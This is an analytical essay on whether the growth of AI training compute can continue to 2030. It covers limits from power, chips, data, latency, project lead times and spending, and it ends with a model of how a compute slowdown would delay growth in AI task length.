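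The trend did break. If it had continued until July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, a training run would have used about 5 × 10^29 FLOP and cost more than $2 trillion. Grok 4 used about a thousandth of that compute and cost around $500 million.

Lohn and Musser were less accurate about when the slowdown began. They thought the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, whereas later data put the slowdown at about 2018. There was some sign of this in their own figures, where GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with the 20,000 expected from the trend.

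They also expected future progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and specialized models than on "massive increases in compute usage". But Grok 4 used 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, which covers Lohn's 2023 follow-up, says demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. However, Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

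Their guess about GPT-4 was much better. They expected training to take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI later estimated that it took about half that much compute, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it cost more than $100 million.

The cost argument ruled out compute growing 11.5-fold a year, a doubling every 3.4 months, but not fivefold a year, roughly the rate developers have sustained since 2020.

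### Four limits on a training run in 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year. At that rate, the largest training run would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The study covers what is technically possible and leaves open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

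| Limit | Available to one developer by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Does not depend on supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

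Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit that developers reach, followed by chips.

Training compute could still reach the target of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 at recent growth rates. The target is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so compute would have to triple each year for five and a half years. If nobody has trained a model with more compute than Grok 4 by the end of 2026, it would have to grow 4.5-fold each year for the remaining four years. With 16-bit numbers and 35 percent utilisation, the training run would need about 16 data centres the size of Colossus 2, working together for nine months.

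#### Power

Epoch AI estimated the power for such a run from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become 4 times as efficient, that 8-bit numbers would double the efficiency again, and that the run would last 3 times as long:

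27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

which Epoch AI rounds to 6 GW.

OpenAI may have that much power well before 2030. It had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. But OpenAI's capacity is spread over many sites, and it also needs that capacity to serve customers.

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) yearly outlook, published in November 2026, lists 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of about 50 GW, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). The sites average a little over half a gigawatt each, so the run would need about eleven sites of that size. A developer would therefore probably have to train one model across several sites. Epoch AI considered this feasible and thought network links would be easier to obtain than electricity.

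Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, and the new outlook projects about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under current policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). One run drawing six gigawatts for a whole year would use 53 TWh, or about 5 percent of the projected 2030 total. The projection implies growth of 15.6 percent a year, close to the 15 percent that Epoch AI assumed for US data centres in 2024.

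The IEA's figures for AI alone imply slower growth. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from earlier in 2026, forecasts that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres will triple from 2025 to 2030, or grow 25 percent a year. Epoch AI had assumed that power capacity for AI in the US would grow 47 percent a year. If chips keep becoming 28 percent more efficient each year, tripling the electricity supports about ten times as much computing after five years (3 × 1.28^5). Computing would then grow by a factor of 1.6 a year, whereas the world's AI chip capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026.

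The IEA's projection may well be too low. In 2025 the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent while the stock of AI chips tripled, and better efficiency explains only part of the gap. Some of the new chips were probably not running yet, and others may be in data centres that the IEA does not count as AI-focused.

Local grids are a more immediate problem than the world total. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more electricity than current peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese report on the same outlook. US developers are turning to on-site gas generators, which Epoch AI had suggested as a way around slow grids. The IEA finds that these developers have to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than their data centres need, because demand swings so much. Gas turbines are also in short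 supply after orders rose 70 percent in 2025.

#### Chips, data and latency

Chips look like less of a constraint than power. In Epoch AI's central estimate, a developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. At that ratio, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 22 million, slightly more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. But Josh You finds that the capacity sold has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Even if that factor fell to 1.5 from now on, the total stock would pass 180 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need about an eighth of it.

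Epoch AI correctly predicted in 2024 that high-bandwidth memory would hold back chip production. The IEA now expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

Data is harder to judge because needs depend on the type of model. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that models made of many experts, with only a few active at a time, may learn most efficiently from about 240 tokens per active parameter. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens,

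tokens = √(40 × training compute)

For 2 × 10^29 FLOP, this gives about 2,800 trillion tokens. The largest disclosed datasets that Nesov cites have 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, so 40 trillion tokens can serve as 200 trillion, about a fourteenth of what the run would need.

Text alone would therefore not be enough. Epoch AI's range for data is so wide because it includes images, video and sound, and nobody knows how much these would help a language model. Developers could also use more of the compute for post-training, which depends more on suitable problems than on text. In 2025, Nesov saw no public evidence that post-training could make good use of so much compute. Reasoning models have improved rapidly since then, which weakens this doubt but does not show that post-training will keep producing gains at a scale hundreds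 of times larger.

Latency, the delay before a result is ready, limits the size of a training run. A computer must finish one batch of examples and update the model before it starts the next, and each batch takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Larger batches help only up to a point. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for this limit is 15 times the computation of the run projected for 2030 and about 6,000 times that of Grok 4, so no training run has come close enough to test it.

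### Longer lead times

Even if supply is sufficient, it may arrive late. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute would grow more slowly because larger projects take longer. They define lead time as the time from planning a new model to releasing it, and estimate how it rises as a company invests more in compute.

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Lead time |
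|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times matter because investors don't know what AI will earn. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for one expansion, wait for its products to bring in money, and only then decide on the next. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. If every expansion takes longer than the last, investors also wait longer to see what AI earns.

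Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030, but Edelman and Ho's adjustment moves the date to about 2035.

The five-year delay is less certain than the direction. A trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion, so adding one year per tenfold increase would delay OpenAI by only about two years. Edelman and Ho get a longer delay by letting the waits accumulate. They also write in one place that a tenfold increase adds eight months, not a year, and accept that four months is plausible.

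No such slowdown had appeared by late 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute that year as in 2025, faster than the 2.2-fold annual growth they started from. Construction is also running ahead of their dates. They expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, while Epoch AI now lists it with 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. But the longest delays in their table come from building chip factories, and no AI company had yet invested enough in compute to face those delays.

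Edelman and Ho also thought that training compute could keep growing fivefold for another year or two after a company's total compute slowed, because the company could use a larger share of its compute for training.

### Why runs longer than nine months stop paying

Longer runs have supplied part of the growth in training compute, and this source will run out even if companies can buy all the chips they want. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a fixed date. Starting earlier leaves more time for training, but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If better chips and algorithms together make each dollar *g* times as productive every year, a run of *L* years achieves an amount proportional to

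*L* × *g*^(−*L*)

This is largest when *L* = 1 / ln *g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips' price-performance by 1.35, so *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. A run that starts earlier would produce a worse model for the same money.

This limit on training time ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months. With training times growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, leading developers would reach it in about May 2027, though this could happen any time from August 2025 to September 2029. If everything else stayed the same, growth in training compute would then fall from a factor of 5 a year to about 3.6 (5 / 1.4).

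Faster progress in algorithms would bring the limit forward. If they improved ninefold a year, twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the best length would be less than five months. Developers can make up for the lost growth by using more chips, but they then depend more on global chip production.

### A growing share of the world's chips

The leading companies have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. Suppose their share is 20 percent, their compute grows 4 times a year, and the world's grows 3 times. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year and doubles after

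log 2 / log(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years

The share would reach 80 percent after nearly five years. World capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate the share would double in about 19 months.

Once the two companies use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For their compute to keep growing 4 times a year, chip production would have to grow at the same rate. Price-performance improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so spending would have to grow 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI considers $1 trillion a plausible level of yearly AI investment in 2027. Three years of such growth would raise it to nearly $20 trillion in 2030, almost a fifth of current world output.

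Spending is already too large for technology companies to fund themselves. The IEA puts their capital expenditure at more than $400 billion in 2025, with a further 75 percent increase expected in 2026. It concludes that construction now depends on capital markets, and therefore on what investors believe AI will earn.

Those beliefs weakened in late 2026. On 13 November the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of worldwide spending on AI chips.

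| Year | New forecast | Change from the previous forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $627 billion | −19 percent |
| 2028 | $758 billion | −28 percent |
| 2029 | $796 billion | −41 percent |
| 2030 | $923 billion | −40 percent |

EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to weaker growth in new revenue at the leading AI developers, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 GW of US data centres. 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026) explains that most of the cut reflects lower prices, including smaller profit margins at Nvidia, rather than a collapse in the number of chips. TMTPost's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元* reports that the forecast for shipments from 2026 to 2030 fell by only 17 percent.

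The new figures imply that spending will grow about 14 percent a year from 2027 to 2030. With price-performance improving 1.49 times a year, the capacity sold would grow about 1.7 times a year, or somewhat faster if prices fall as SemiAnalysis expects. SemiAnalysis revised its forecast after only 11 days, so neither version deserves much confidence. But even in the earlier version, spending grew about 25 percent a year, far below the 2.7 times that the leading companies would eventually need.

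Nesov calculates that the machines used to train leading models will become about 2,000 times as fast from 2022 to 2028, when one machine will cost $140 billion. If spending then stopped growing, progress would depend on better chips. With price-performance improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Readers of Nesov's post disputed the size of this slowdown. One expected chip production and chip speed together to keep growing by a factor of 1.56 a year, which would shorten the wait from 22 years to 17. Others pointed to chip makers' profit margins, which could shrink once demand stops rising. Nesov replied that even removing a 60 percent margin would save less than three years.

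### The case for continued growth

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicts in his April 2026 essay that effective compute will grow another thousandfold by the end of 2028. He argues that chips, memory and the links between chips are improving while investment grows, and that the effects multiply. He thinks sceptics go wrong by looking at one limit at a time.

The prediction's meaning depends heavily on whether effective compute includes savings from better algorithms. If it does, as is usual, a thousandfold increase by then requires growth of about 12.6 times a year, slightly below the recent rate of about 15. A slowdown would not change the forecast much. If growth in training compute fell to 3.6 times a year and algorithms kept improving 2.8 times a year, the thousandfold increase would arrive in about April 2029.

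But Suleyman's essay defines effective compute as the number of calculations a computer can actually run during training. On that definition the forecast is far above the trend, since growth of 5 times a year gives only an 80-fold increase by the end of 2028. The forecast is much more believable under the usual meaning of the term. It is then also consistent with the view of the Washington think tank CNAS (2024), which judged a millionfold increase over GPT-4 possible within expected cost and hardware limits. Growth of 15 times a year would produce that increase by about May 2028.

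Suleyman accepts that energy is a constraint, but notes that solar power has become nearly 100 times cheaper in fifty years and batteries 97 percent cheaper in thirty. He thinks it plausible that companies will be adding 200 GW of computing a year by 2030. This is hard to reconcile with the IEA's outlook, in which the world's data centres together use an average of about 114 GW in 2030.

The optimists have better evidence from data-centre construction. Using satellite images, the IEA found that the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months. In its November outlook, the IEA forecasts $4 trillion of spending on data centres by 2030, according to Morales. Companies can still cancel projects, and the IEA does not expect all of them to go ahead, but those already under construction will add capacity for several years.

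Revenue has also grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The higher rental prices of early 2026 support this. SemiAnalysis's reasons for its November cut suggest that revenue growth has since weakened, although a chip shortage could itself limit a company's sales.

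AI might also pay for its own expansion by speeding up economic growth. A trillion dollars a year is almost 1 percent of world output now, but would be a smaller share of a much larger economy. Epoch AI thinks the leading companies could keep quadrupling their compute only if something like this happened. One economic model, GATE, implies that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI, a result that Edelman and Ho consider dubious. The IEA sees early signs of higher productivity in some sectors, but these are far short of the growth needed to fund such an expansion.

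Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that, up to 2030, AI progress could plausibly slow because of limits on data or energy, continue at its current pace, or speed up sharply if AI accelerates AI research.

### What a slowdown would do to AI's abilities

A compute forecast does not directly show what AI will be able to do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link compute to AI capability using METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete.

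They begin with two equations. Task length *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. If *E* grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of a company's research compute. The two equations then give

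growth of task length = *k* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of research compute

where *k* is the percentage by which task length rises when training compute rises 1 percent. The growth rates are continuous ones, so they are proportional to the logarithm of the yearly factor. Falling from 4 times a year to 2 times halves the growth rate. If task length had been doubling every seven months, it would then double every 14.

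The forecast works only if *k* stays constant. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. They estimated most of the task lengths from other tests. A single value of *k* for all 30 data points explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups, and 95 percent after they corrected for differences in how efficiently the developers had used compute. Their estimate of *k* is 0.454, so a model trained with ten times the compute can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long.

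This is reasonable support from a small sample. Gains levelled off slightly among the largest models, and a curve that allowed for this levelling off fitted the data a little better.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the equation to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2029 on the old trend and in 2033 with the slowdown. The delay for 80 percent reliability on the same tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI has more progress left to make when the slowdown begins. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and 50 percent reliability on week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

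The model leaves out researchers, both human and AI. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and find that halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of task length by about 45 percent instead of 50. But this version still assumes that the research workforce grows at the pace of hiring, while AI researchers could multiply much faster.

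Evidence from 2026 makes that assumption harder to defend. Task length and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025. One estimate from early 2026 put task length growth at about tenfold a year, so the equation would require compute to grow almost as fast. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year, which means its computing power was growing about sixfold once better chips are included, and OpenAI's spending was growing more slowly. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing research. Tadepalli objects that extra compute for experiments explains much of it, which is closer to how Whitfill and colleagues think progress works, but still attributes a substantial part to AI's labour.
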